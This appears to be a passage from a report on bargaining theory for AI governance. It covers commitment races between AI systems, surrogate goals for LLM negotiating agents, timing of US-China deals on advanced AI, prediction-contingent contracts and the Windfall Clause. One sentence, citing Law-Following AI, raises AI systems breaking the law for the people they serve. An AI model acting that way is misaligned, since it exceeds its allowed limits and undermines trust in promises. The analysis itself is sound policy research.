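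ROSE still rewards a party for giving up harmful actions that would benefit it. Suppose A can do something that earns it 10 and costs B 100, and the two can pay each other. If they took A's action as the fallback, preventing it would save them 90 in total, and splitting that evenly would give A 10 + 45 = 55 for holding back. Under ROSE, B pays A only the 10 it gives up. This greatly reduces the reward for finding ways to hurt others, but a developer could still profit by finding a harmful project that would also make money.

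Some disputes have several ROSE solutions, and the parties may disagree about which to use. The ROSE proposal suggests narrowing the dispute in steps. If A favours a split of 60 to 40 and B favours 40 to 60, each can guarantee the other at least 40, and they then bargain over the remaining 20. If each again wants 60% of what remains, they can raise the guarantee to 48 and bargain over the last 4. If talks broke down at that point, they would lose only 4 in total.

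This works only if the guarantees hold. Otherwise, a stubborn party could threaten to destroy everything unless it got the last 4. The author is unsure that ROSE is the right solution and has no argument that real parties would arrive at it by themselves.

### Commitments made before the talks

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would leave each with −50. If neither makes a commitment, they split it evenly. But if A binds itself to fight unless it gets 60, and B learns of this in time, B's best response is to accept 40. A government might bind itself through a law that its parliament would be slow to repeal, and an AI developer might build the demand into the system that negotiates for it.

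B can do the same. If both commit to 60 before learning what the other has done, they have claimed 120 units out of 100 and must fight. Let p be the chance that the other side has committed. Committing is worth 60(1 − p) − 50p, while waiting is worth 50(1 − p) + 40p. These values are equal when p = 10%. If each side commits 10% of the time, neither can do better by changing its behaviour, and they go to war 1% of the time.

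This calculation assumes that each side knows how likely the other is to commit. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) drops that assumption. It divides an encounter between two AI systems into two phases. In the first, each system can commit to a bargaining procedure, prepare, or open and close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. In the second, which begins once each knows which procedure the other will use, they state their demands and what they will do if those demands conflict.

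The procedures can be conditional. DiGiovanni's example is a system that demands everything if it can prove that the other will give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Two such systems can still clash, even if each can read the other's procedure and adjust its own demand, because a system that is known to adjust invites a higher demand. If A expects B to look at A's commitment and then lower its own demand to fit, A has a reason to demand 80 instead of 60. B may therefore prefer to commit without looking, even though this risks a war.

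B may also close its channel for a while. DiGiovanni describes a system that wants to use a sophisticated procedure but can't yet prove that it will. It stops listening so that the other side has nothing to gain by committing first. If the other side does the same, they may discover too late that their demands conflict.

DiGiovanni's model leaves out private information, reputation and the choices of human developers, and it assumes that every commitment is fully credible. It therefore applies better to future AI systems that can inspect each other than to governments, which often doubt each other's commitments. Its main contribution is showing that better verification may not prevent a clash, because a party may choose not to know what the other has committed to.

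Some responses to an excessive demand are safer than conceding or fighting. Yudkowsky suggested that a party accept less than it considers fair only if the other side also gets less than it would under the fair terms. If the party thinks 100 each is fair, it might also accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, or 96 and 98. The other side then loses by exaggerating what it considers fair. Two parties whose ideas of fairness differ a little can usually find terms they both accept, though they waste some value. If their ideas are too far apart, they still end up with the fallback.

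### Making a clash less harmful

Parties can agree beforehand to make a clash less destructive, even if they can't prevent it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how they bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, two countries that would fight over a territory could agree to hold a lottery instead, with each country's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war. The stronger country keeps its advantage, and both avoid the destruction of war.

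The countries may still disagree about the odds of winning a war. If A thinks it would win 70% of the time and B thinks each side has an even chance, they might fight because they could not agree on a lottery.

A party can make another kind of safe Pareto improvement by itself, by adopting a surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies this method in agents built on language models. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to deal with criminals who might delete its patient records. The hospital could make the agent care as much about the deletion of a worthless file as about the deletion of the records. The criminals could then demand the same payment by threatening the file instead, and if the agent refused, no patient would suffer.

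The criminals must believe that the agent really cares about the file. If they ignore it and threaten the records, the agent responds as it would have anyway. The hospital doesn't need to work out who has the stronger bargaining position. Unlike a promise never to pay, a surrogate goal also doesn't hurt the other side. But people who would never endanger patients might threaten a worthless file, so the hospital could face more threats.

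*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) examines whether parties would choose such improvements out of self-interest. Each party acts through a computer program that can read the other programs' code. The programs bargain as usual, but if their demands conflict, they compare lists of outcomes they would accept instead. Under certain assumptions, each party gets at least as much as it would under the efficient agreement it likes least. An agreement is efficient if no other would make one party better off without making another worse off. In the territory example, the worst efficient agreement for either side gives it 0, so conflicting demands would leave each side with at least 0 instead of −50.

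That guarantee could change what the parties demand. If a clash is worth 0 instead of −50 in the earlier calculation, each side would commit to demanding 60 in 20% of cases instead of 10%. They would clash 4% of the time instead of 1%, and both would be worse off, with an expected payoff of 48 each instead of 49.

The 2024 paper's programs guard against part of this problem. They renegotiate only if the other program makes the same demands as it would against a program that never renegotiates. But this condition can't detect a party that chose a high fixed demand because it expected clashes to be mild.

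One of the paper's authors has also acknowledged a flaw in its argument that each party would choose to extend its list. The argument assumes that the other party would not respond by shortening its own list, but a reader pointed out that it might have a reason to, namely to get a better outcome for itself. The author has suggested that a party extend its list only on condition that the other does not punish it, but is not very confident that this works.

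An improvement may also be hard to find. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives efficient methods for deciding whether one exists in some settings, but shows that the problem is computationally hard in others. Research continues on how widely the idea applies, including in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026).

DiGiovanni warns in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, could lock in commitments that rule out a safe Pareto improvement. Before building a fixed demand into its negotiating system, a developer should therefore make sure the system can still accept a less destructive way to settle a clash.

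## Choosing when to settle

Two rivals with equal chances of winning a race both have a reason to insure themselves against losing by agreeing that the winner will share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements about advanced AI are therefore possible only while nobody knows who will win.

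### What a sure share is worth

In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and are racing for a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. With base-10 logarithms, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0.

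If the United States has a chance p of winning, the race is worth 4p to it and 4(1 − p) to China. To compare this with a deal, we need each side's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that it values exactly as much as the gamble. A guaranteed r units is worth log₁₀ r, so the United States is indifferent when log₁₀ r = 4p. The two certainty equivalents are

10^(4p) for the United States and 10^(4(1 − p)) for China.

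At even odds, the race gives each side about 5,000 units on average, but each fears losing so much that it would accept any guaranteed amount above 10² = 100. A deal can divide all 10,000 units, so the surplus is 10,000 − 100 − 100 = 9,800. The surplus shrinks as the race becomes more one-sided.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Other side's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
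| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Until one side is certain to win, some deal is better for both than racing. Both sides do better with an even split as long as neither's chance of winning exceeds about 92.5%. But the surplus from a deal doesn't determine how the parties will divide it. At even odds, either country could get anywhere from 100 to 9,900 units and still do better than by racing, so settling early also leaves the most to argue about.

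### Why waiting costs both sides, and why the leader may wait anyway

Suppose the two countries have even odds of winning today, but within a year one of them will have a 90% chance. The surplus will by then have fallen from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever country is ahead.

Forethought shows that both sides can expect the surplus to shrink, whatever the starting odds. If they thought the American chance of winning would rise next year, they would already have raised their estimate today, so any possible rise must be balanced by a possible fall. But the surplus falls more when the odds become more lopsided than it rises when they become less so. If the leader's chance is 90% now and is equally likely to become 99% or 81%, the surplus will be 879 or 8,256. The average is 4,568, compared with 6,016 today.

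The loss from delay comes from risk, because both countries are exposed to bad news about the race until they sign. A later deal would still divide the full 10,000 units.

The leader may still prefer to wait. Suppose that whenever the countries settle, each gets its minimum plus half the surplus. If they settle today, the leader gets 6,989 units and the trailing country gets 3,011. If they settle after a year, the leader gets either 9,560 or 5,866, and it values that uncertain outcome as much as a certain 7,488. The trailing country gets either 440 or 4,134, which it values as much as a certain 1,349. The leader therefore gains from delay, while the trailing country wants to sign now.

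The trailing country can offer the leader some of its resources to settle. If it gives up 1,000 of its 3,011 units, it keeps 2,011 and the leader gets 7,989. Both then do better than by waiting, as they would with any transfer between about 499 and 1,661 units. Forethought concludes that both parties should prefer an early deal, but a leader that knows the other side would give up 1,661 has a reason to reject 1,000. The transfer would have to be a promise of future resources, since neither country has that much today.

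### How far the result depends on the assumptions

A party that values every unit equally gains nothing from insurance. At even odds, the minimum it would accept is 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 5,000.5 units. Two such parties would together demand 10,001 units, one more than the deal offers, so there is no surplus. But only one side needs to dislike risk for a surplus to exist. If China still valued resources logarithmically, the minimums would be 5,000.5 and 100, leaving a surplus of about 4,900.

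Even two parties that don't mind risk can gain from a deal if racing could harm them both. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a race that could end in a great-power war, a catastrophic misuse of AI or loss of control of AI systems. If the race had a 10% chance of leaving both sides with nothing, their combined demands would fall to 0.9 × 10,001, or about 9,001, and the surplus would be 999. This gain exists only if the deal removes the danger, and two countries that agreed to share the proceeds but kept building at the same speed would still face it.

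A shared danger can also slow a race without an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and safety research advances at half the firms' full speed. Slowing to match it would cut profit growth to 5%, so both firms would do better by slowing down if racing carried a constant disaster risk above 5% a year.

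Firms might race despite the danger, because a firm that slows down alone does not reduce the danger its rival creates. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, that both racing and restraint are possible when it is intermediate, and that racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is high. An agreement could be most useful in the middle range, where restraint would hold if both firms expected it. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

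Forethought's large surplus also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI will make a decisive strategic advantage possible, because the winner would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could accept. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes such a "strategic monopoly" from a weaker form of dominance that leaves nuclear deterrence in place. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that the race has no finish line. Supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities, so a week's lead would not secure it.

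A less decisive race makes the surplus smaller but doesn't eliminate it. If the winner got 9,000 units and the loser 1,000, each side's minimum at even odds would be √(9,000 × 1,000) = 3,000, leaving a surplus of 4,000. Governments that expect the loser to remain a substantial power can still gain from an early deal, though they have less reason to hurry.

### Rival estimates of the odds

So far, both sides have agreed on the odds. If the United States is instead 95% sure it will win and China is 90% sure it will, their minimums are 6,310 and 3,981 units. These add up to about 10,291, so no division of 10,000 units can satisfy both.

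In the model, both sides fear losing so much that they can agree even when both are very overconfident. If each is 90% sure of winning, they demand only 7,962 units in total, so both would still accept an even split. Two parties that valued every unit equally could not agree if each thought it had even a 51% chance of winning.

In negotiations over AI, both sides could plausibly be overconfident. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, and attempts to measure them are often wrong. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its computer systems. Trump has insisted that the United States is "leading China, and all others".

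A country can gain by overstating its confidence. Suppose both countries privately think the odds are even, but the United States persuades China that it is 90% sure of winning. Its apparent minimum rises from 100 to 3,981. If the two then split the apparent surplus evenly, the United States gets about 6,941 units instead of 5,000. If China also persuades the United States that it is 90% sure, each gets 5,000 again. If one of them claims 95% instead, their apparent minimums add up to more than 10,000, and they may end up in a race that each privately values at 100.

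Boasting is also dangerous outside the negotiations. Patell and Guest warn that if America's adversaries think it is close to overwhelming power, they may take extreme preventive action, even at the risk of nuclear war. The United States would therefore want China's negotiators, but not its generals, to believe in the American lead, which it can't easily arrange.

### When one side grows stronger

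Suppose the two countries agree to an even split when their odds are even. Some years later, the United States comes to believe it could break the deal and take everything. Once it puts its chance of success above 92.5%, it prefers the attempt to its guaranteed 5,000 units. At 99%, it would want at least 9,120 units to stay in the deal. Forethought acknowledges that sanctions and a damaged reputation would not deter a country that was about to dominate the others.

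Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A government that sincerely promises restraint may also be replaced by a more aggressive one, or change its own aims as domination comes within reach, which they call the type shift problem. Sacrifices made in advance are weak evidence that a state will keep its promise, because a state planning to break it would also make them to avoid an attack in the meantime. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about placing assets in escrow, so that a state loses them only if it breaks its word, but the assets would have to be worth more to the state than domination. *Law-Following AI 3* adds that if AI systems will break the law for the people they serve, promises about what those people will do with advanced AI become harder to believe.

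A country that expects to become the weaker side can foresee all this, so it may refuse a generous offer and fight while its chances are still good. Political scientists call this preventive war. Fearon modelled the problem in 1995, and Dustin Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested the model with students playing for money.

In each round, player A proposed how to divide one point, worth a dollar, and player B accepted or refused. If B refused, both paid 0.2 points and a computer drew a winner, who received the full point in that round and all later ones. Everyone knew that A's chance of winning the draw was 30% in the first round and 70% from the second round onwards. After each round, the computer continued the game with probability 0.7 for one group of 36 students and 0.3 for another.

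With a 0.7 chance of continuing, the game lasts 3.33 rounds on average. If B refuses at the start, it can expect 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 2.13 points. If B accepts, A will use its stronger position to leave B only 0.24 points a round from the second round on, or 0.56 in total. Even if A gives B the whole point in the first round, B gets 1.56, so it should refuse every offer. With a 0.3 chance of continuing, the later rounds matter much less, and B should accept a first offer of about 0.73.

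Each group went through the experiment twice. In the first run, overall refusal rates were almost identical in the longer and shorter games. In the second, players refused 63% of first-round offers in the longer game and 51% in the shorter one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.08). The difference was much clearer for offers of at least 0.7, of which they refused 61% in the longer game and 35% in the shorter one. Tingley takes this as substantial support for the model, since a longer future made costly breakdowns more common. But the players did not follow the model closely. It predicted that B would refuse every offer in the longer game, and in the shorter game A offered only 0.63 on average, too little for a rational opponent to accept.

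The students also knew which side would grow stronger, which countries in an AI race often do not. A country that thinks it may become the stronger side has less reason to fight now. Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that either superpower would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think war would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

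In the model, B refuses because it sincerely expects acceptance to leave it worse off. Offering more today won't change its mind, because it fears what A will do later. A negotiator facing such a refusal needs to protect the other side's future position. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by a single betrayal, or jointly build an enforcement force run by AI systems bound to the treaty. A commentary from LawAI describes a joint US-Chinese laboratory whose members would split the computing power for running AI about equally. Forethought is unsure whether such arrangements would work, but is more hopeful than not. All of them require each side to see what the other is building, but the technology for a decisive betrayal could be easy to develop in secret.

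### Binding the future before understanding it

A deal that both sides can enforce might still be unwise. According to Forethought, many people think we should delay lasting decisions until we know more about the world that advanced AI creates and have had time to reflect on our values. Someone might sign away a claim to distant resources because they see no use for them, then discover many uses they care about. The worry is that people will realize, too late to undo the deal, that their reasoning was poor from the start. This is different from losing a fair bet, which may have been reasonable to make.

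Russia's privatisation in the 1990s shows how this can happen. The government gave every citizen vouchers representing a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A few insiders became extremely rich.

Forethought proposes safeguards mainly for deals between individuals. For example, a cautious person might give up part of a possible windfall from space in return for a guaranteed minimum from someone more willing to take risks. One possible safeguard is to require people to pass a test of their understanding before they make such a deal. This might have helped the Russian voucher holders, but people would disagree about how much understanding to require, and nobody could make a government take the test.

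Another safeguard would let a judge, or a future AI system that the parties agreed on, void a deal if someone had seriously misjudged it given what they could have known at the time. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or by mistake, though poor judgement alone is rarely enough. But whoever loses out from a deal has a strong incentive to claim a misunderstanding, so a broad right to void deals would create a new opportunity for strategic disagreement.

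A cap on commitments looks sturdier. Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to commit more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. A similar limit could work well for the two countries. If they agree to split only 1,000 of the 10,000 units evenly and let the winner keep the rest, the winner will end up with 9,500 units and the loser with 500. At even odds, this deal is worth √(9,500 × 500), or about 2,179 units, to each country, compared with 100 for racing without a deal and 5,000 for sharing everything. The small deal is so valuable because it saves the loser from near-total ruin. It leaves 90% of the resources outside the treaty, and the winner would gain only 500 units by breaking it. An expiry date could also limit the damage from a bad decision.

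These safeguards do little for people outside the deal. Forethought says that voluntary deals leave nobody else worse off and that two great powers would create a more diverse future than one. But if the United States and China divided nearly all future resources between them, other countries could lose what they might have gained from a wider agreement.

A reader of Forethought's summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, would prefer the two governments to agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to make it safe. Such a pause could also weaken the case for settling quickly. In Forethought's model, the surplus shrinks because the odds change, so if a pause kept the odds steady, the parties would lose little by taking time to think. They would still have to enforce the pause, and the leader would have to agree to give up the chance to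 extend its lead.

### Agreeing before anyone knows their role

Forethought's argument resembles an older one about fairness. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls each asked what rules people would choose if they did not know what position they would have in society. Harsanyi argued that they would choose the rules with the highest total welfare, suitably weighted, while Rawls thought they would choose rules that protect whoever ended up worst off. Both expected this ignorance to lead people to agree, because nobody could favour their own position.

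Uncertainty about the race does not have this effect on a deal that names the countries. At even odds, the United States and China would each rather have 60% than 50%. But they could instead write a rule that sets shares for the winner and the loser. At even odds, each would want the loser to get 5,000 units, since each is as likely to lose as to win. If the American chance of winning is 90%, the United States would want the loser to get only 1,000 units, while China would want the loser to get 9,000.

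Settling early therefore makes agreement easier if the parties write the terms for roles that either might end up in. A safety test, for example, is easier to agree on before anyone knows whose models will fail it. The veil of ignorance is only partial, since governments know who they are and have some idea of their chances. A rule for the winner and the loser also depends on the winner handing over 5,000 units when it may no longer need to.

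## Writing terms that make holding out pay less

Even when parties are ready to settle, the wording of the deal may give one of them a reason to wait. Objecting is worthwhile when qg − b(s − d) > k, so drafters who want fewer objections can try to change any part of that condition. They can reduce the extra value g that an objector might win, or its chance q of winning it. They can also improve the offer s relative to the fallback d, or raise the chance b that a party loses the deal by objecting.

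### Agreements that expire

Parties have less to fight over if the deal won't last. In the earlier war of attrition (60 a year for the winner, 40 for the loser and a loss of 10 during delay), the standoff lasted 10 years on average at a discount rate of 0.02. At signing, the winner's extra 20 a year is worth 1,000 if the deal is permanent, but only about 181 if it runs for ten years.

Conceding is then worth about 363. A side that waits a year to concede loses 2% of that, or 7.3, plus the 10 from delay. Each side therefore concedes at a rate of 17.3/181 = 0.095 a year, and the average delay falls to about 5 years.

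This calculation ignores what happens after the deal expires, which makes a large difference to the delay. If the parties expect to bargain again on equal terms every ten years, waiting also postpones all the later deals and loses the full 50 a year. Each side then concedes at a rate of 50/181 = 0.28, and the average delay is only 1.8 years. But if the winner of the first deal is sure to win every renewal, the ten-year deal is worth as much as a permanent one, and the average delay returns to 10 years.

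Even on equal terms, the parties gain nothing from the shorter wait. Each can expect 2,000, the same as with a permanent deal, because the standoffs at each renewal offset what they save at the start. The people a safety rule protects are better off for the first few decades, since they get a rule much sooner and then have one about 85% of the time.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. According to Forethought, this was partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would turn out to be, and the promise of a review arguably made the treaty possible. A government that feared giving up valuable resources knew it would have another chance to discuss the terms. A review is milder than an expiry date because the old rules continue while the parties talk.

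Forethought suggests that the United States and China first make a deal covering only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and commit to negotiating over the rest near the end of that period. This might also reassure a government that doesn't know how its values will change or doesn't fully trust the AI advice it relies on.

The main danger of a treaty that expires is that countries will race to gain an advantage before it is renewed. Suppose a treaty limits how many data centres each country may build and expires in 2040. A country that starts building in 2039 will enter the new talks in a stronger position. Its rival can foresee this and start in 2038, so the limit may collapse years before it expires. Whoever is ahead by then will also demand better terms, and the parties lose much of the insurance an early deal was supposed to give them.

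Drafters could reduce the incentive to race by keeping the old terms in force until the parties agree on new ones. But the party that the old terms favour could then refuse every change and turn a ten-year deal into a permanent one. An expiry date is safer for a division of chips or income than for a ban on dangerous training runs, since the danger may be greater when the ban ends than when it began.

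### Terms that depend on who was right

When an objection rests on a forecast, negotiators can write a bet on that forecast into the agreement. Both sides may accept terms that favour whoever turns out to be right, even though neither wants a compromise based on the other's forecast.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies two parties, perhaps rival states, that build one AI system to act for both. A policy is efficient here if no change would help one party, by its own beliefs, without hurting the other. Critch proved that an efficient system gives each party's interests a fixed weight only when the parties share the same beliefs. If their beliefs differ, the system has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the system then observed.

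Suppose A and B start with equal weights. A gives an event a probability of 0.8, B gives it 0.4, and the event happens. The products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the weights become two thirds for A and one third for B. If the event had not happened, the products would have been 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and B would have had three quarters of the weight.

Both parties prefer these terms to equal weights, so both have a reason to sign. A expects an average weight of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4, or about 58%. B, using its own probabilities, also expects about 58% for itself, although the two estimates can't both be right.

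In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure it will see a green one. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch shows that no robot with fixed weights can offer them an expected 27 each.

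Such terms help most with sincere disagreements about facts, because a party that is confident in its forecast can sign without first convincing the others. For example, an AI treaty could automatically tighten its testing rules if the number of serious incidents passed an agreed level, and relax them if it didn't. Like any bet, such a clause hurts a party that misstates its forecast.

The parties would still have reasons to lie about their beliefs. Critch assumes that each knows what the other believes and that neither wants to change its mind after learning this. He lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem, because a party might exaggerate its fallback to get a larger starting weight, or misstate its beliefs to make the system's decisions seem more important to it.

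A party can also gain by understating how much it disagrees. Suppose the system divides resources in proportion to the weights, both parties value resources logarithmically, and A knows that B will report a probability of 0.4. If A reports its true probability of 0.8, the terms are worth as much to it as a guaranteed 55% of the resources. A does better to report 0.69. It then gets 63% instead of 67% if the event happens, but 34% instead of 25% if it doesn't. This raises the value of the terms to A to a guaranteed 56% and lowers their value to B from 54% to 52%. B has the same incentive to move its report towards A's.

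Honest parties might not keep to the deal either. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest that such terms could make negotiations more successful if the parties are still willing to uphold the contract once they know who won the bets. After five events like the one above, A's weight would be 32 times B's, leaving B with 3%. A party that called an event impossible would lose all its weight if the event happened. Few governments would keep honouring such an agreement, so the drafters might guarantee each party a minimum weight, although this makes the bets less attractive.

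Prediction also can't settle everything. The parties still have to agree on the starting weights, because even a system that ignored B completely would be efficient in Critch's sense. Countries with large intelligence services would probably make better forecasts, so poorer countries could reasonably object to the whole method. If two countries agree not to race, nobody can check their predictions about which of them would have won.

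### Sharing gains by a formula fixed in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The amount would depend on a company's profits as a share of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. The paper's illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets.

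| Part of the company's profits, as a share of GWP | Share of that part donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. It owes $488 billion in total, a little under 10% of its profit.

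A company that thinks such profits are unlikely has little reason to fight over the schedule. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning them and put the expected cost of the promise at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Discounting the payments over 41 years at their rate of 10% gives about $1 billion instead, which is still modest for a large technology company.

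However, the promise costs more as the company's chance of success rises. At a 50% chance, it would cost fifty times as much, and small changes in wording would be worth a lot of money. If the 20% rate began at 2% of GWP instead of 1%, the company in the example would owe $47 billion a year instead of $488 billion. Splitting into two companies that earned $2.5 trillion each would save about as much, since together they would owe $45 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and strategic accounting, and think careful drafting could prevent some of this.

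Governments would have their own reasons to dispute the formula. The home country of a leading company could tax the profits and spend the money on its own citizens, whereas the Clause could send money abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest excusing a company from donating if its taxes and donations together exceed a limit. The home country could then raise the company's taxes, leaving less for recipients elsewhere.

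The schedule also doesn't specify who receives the money. The Future of Life Institute has been researching a Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone born on earth would be entitled to a share. The trust would pay the most economically vulnerable people first, so a middle-income country could support the fund but object to the order of payment.

Companies may also change their minds about the promise once they know who is ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the Clause to a model of a race in which companies can move faster by taking less care. In the main example, each of two companies values winning safely at 1, a safe win by its rival at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. Suppose that each would value seeing the whole prize donated at 0.6. Without the Clause, the race ends in disaster about 23% of the time, and each company can expect 0.58.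 If both pledge the whole prize, neither has a reason to take less care, and each gets 0.6. Both should therefore sign while they don't know who will lead.

A company that learns it is ahead may want weaker terms. Suppose that without the Clause, the leader would race so carelessly that it had only a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, giving it a payoff of 0.5. The full pledge would give it 0.6, but a pledge of 62.5% would also remove the danger and give it 0.75. The leader then has a reason to disagree strategically, by attacking a promise that it would keep if pressed.

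In this example, a leader that made a full pledge would do better without the Clause about 72% of the time, according to formulas from Bova and colleagues, who nevertheless conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw. In about 56% of cases, the leader is so far ahead that it could win with no risk of disaster, and keeping the promise would lower its payoff from 1 to 0.6. In the other 16%, it is nearly that far ahead. A smaller pledge would be easier to keep but would discourage racing less.

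States could also share benefits with countries that sign a safety agreement. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review proposals to attract countries that are not at the forefront of AI by giving them AI resources and technology. They also describe a proposal for countries that meet international standards to restrict trade in AI products with those that do not. They cite research which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. That finding supports these proposals only indirectly, because a safety treaty that uses trade as a reward is not a treaty about trade.

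Shared benefits raise the value of signing, and trade restrictions lower the value of staying out. In the larger of the earlier examples, where s = 400, d = 350, g = 100 and k = 5, a party should object if it sees more than a 37% chance of success. Benefits worth 50 to signatories would raise that threshold to about 53%. Adding trade restrictions that lower the fallback by 50 would raise it further, to 62%.

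This works only if the parties can't bargain over the benefits. If signatories receive benefits worth 50 but an objector could hope for another 50, g rises to 150, and the threshold without trade restrictions is only 42%. Several countries would have reason to ask for a different formula. A country without data centres would rather have money than chips, while one with its own chip industry would want access to foreign markets. Leading countries might want to share finished AI services but keep the chips, to avoid helping a rival catch up.

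### Paying parties to stop objecting

The simplest way to end an objection is a side payment, something of value that a party receives in return for accepting terms. When only two countries negotiate, such as when a trailing country offers a side payment to a leader, no other party is waiting for a similar offer. Forethought notes that with many parties, any one of them can threaten to hold out for better terms.

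Suppose ten countries would each gain 20 from an AI treaty and would sign it as it stands. One complains about the cost of inspections, and the country organising the treaty pays it 6 to sign. If complaining costs 1, each of the other nine can now hope to gain 5 by finding a complaint of its own. If they all succeed, the bill rises from 6 to 60. An organiser that values the treaty at 40 would pay one objector but not ten. Keeping the payments secret might delay this, but the others would have even more reason to distrust the organiser if they found out.

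The organiser can protect itself by promising every signatory the same payment. Giving 6 to one objector then costs 60, which is more than the treaty is worth to the organiser, so the objector can see that the organiser will refuse. However, some countries really do lose more than others. If one country would be 15 worse off under the treaty, the organiser can't compensate it without paying all the others 15 too.

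A uniform rule may therefore work better than a uniform amount. For example, the organiser could offer to pay half of each country's documented inspection costs. Countries with higher costs would receive more, but no country could get more just by holding out. Some would probably overstate their costs, so the treaty would need auditors the parties trust.

A closing date makes waiting riskier. In the larger example, objecting was worth 35 before fixed costs when the chance of success was 40% and the chance of losing the deal was 10%. If the offer really lapses unless the organiser gives in, the chance of losing the deal rises to 60%, and objecting is worth only 40 − 30 = 10. If the date also reduces the chance of success to 10%, the chance of losing the deal rises to 90%, and objecting is worth 10 − 45 = −35.

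A deadline works only if the other parties believe it will be enforced, as the Uruguay Round showed. An AI treaty that needed both the United States and China could hardly exclude either of them for signing late. The organiser can avoid this problem by applying the deadline to the payment for signing instead of to the treaty itself. A country might receive 6 for signing in the first year, 3 in the second and nothing after that. It could still join late, but it would no longer gain by being last, unlike the sellers in Iaryczower and Oliveros's model of collective hold-up.

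Some parties hold back because they don't want to be the only one bound by a promise. Bova and colleagues suggest that the Windfall Clause should take effect only if every competitor has signed. This removes the risk of signing early, but it gives each company a veto and lets the last one ask for payment. If the clause took effect after, say, 15 of 20 companies had signed, no single company could veto it, but the remaining five could stay out and compete without its obligations.

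Side payments do the most harm when an objection is sincere and correct. If a country correctly warns that a testing rule will miss dangerous models, paying it to sign ends the complaint but leaves those models undetected. Organisers should compensate countries only for losses, and have an independent reviewer examine any claim that the rule is unsafe before they offer money.

| Term | Motive for objecting that it reduces | How it can fail |
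|---|---|---|
| Limited duration | Hope of securing a larger share for good, or fear of accepting a smaller one for good | Parties race for a stronger position before renewal |
| Terms that depend on predictions | Confidence that events will favour one's own side | Parties misreport their beliefs, or the loser abandons the deal |
| Formula for sharing very large profits | Fear of getting nothing if a rival wins | The leader disputes the formula once it knows it is ahead |
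| Benefits for signatories | A fallback nearly as good as signing | Parties bargain over the benefits |
| The same payment or rule for everyone | Hope of a special payment | A flat payment can't cover unusual losses, and a rule invites inflated claims |
| Closing date for payments | Hope of a better offer later | The organiser extends the date for a party it needs |
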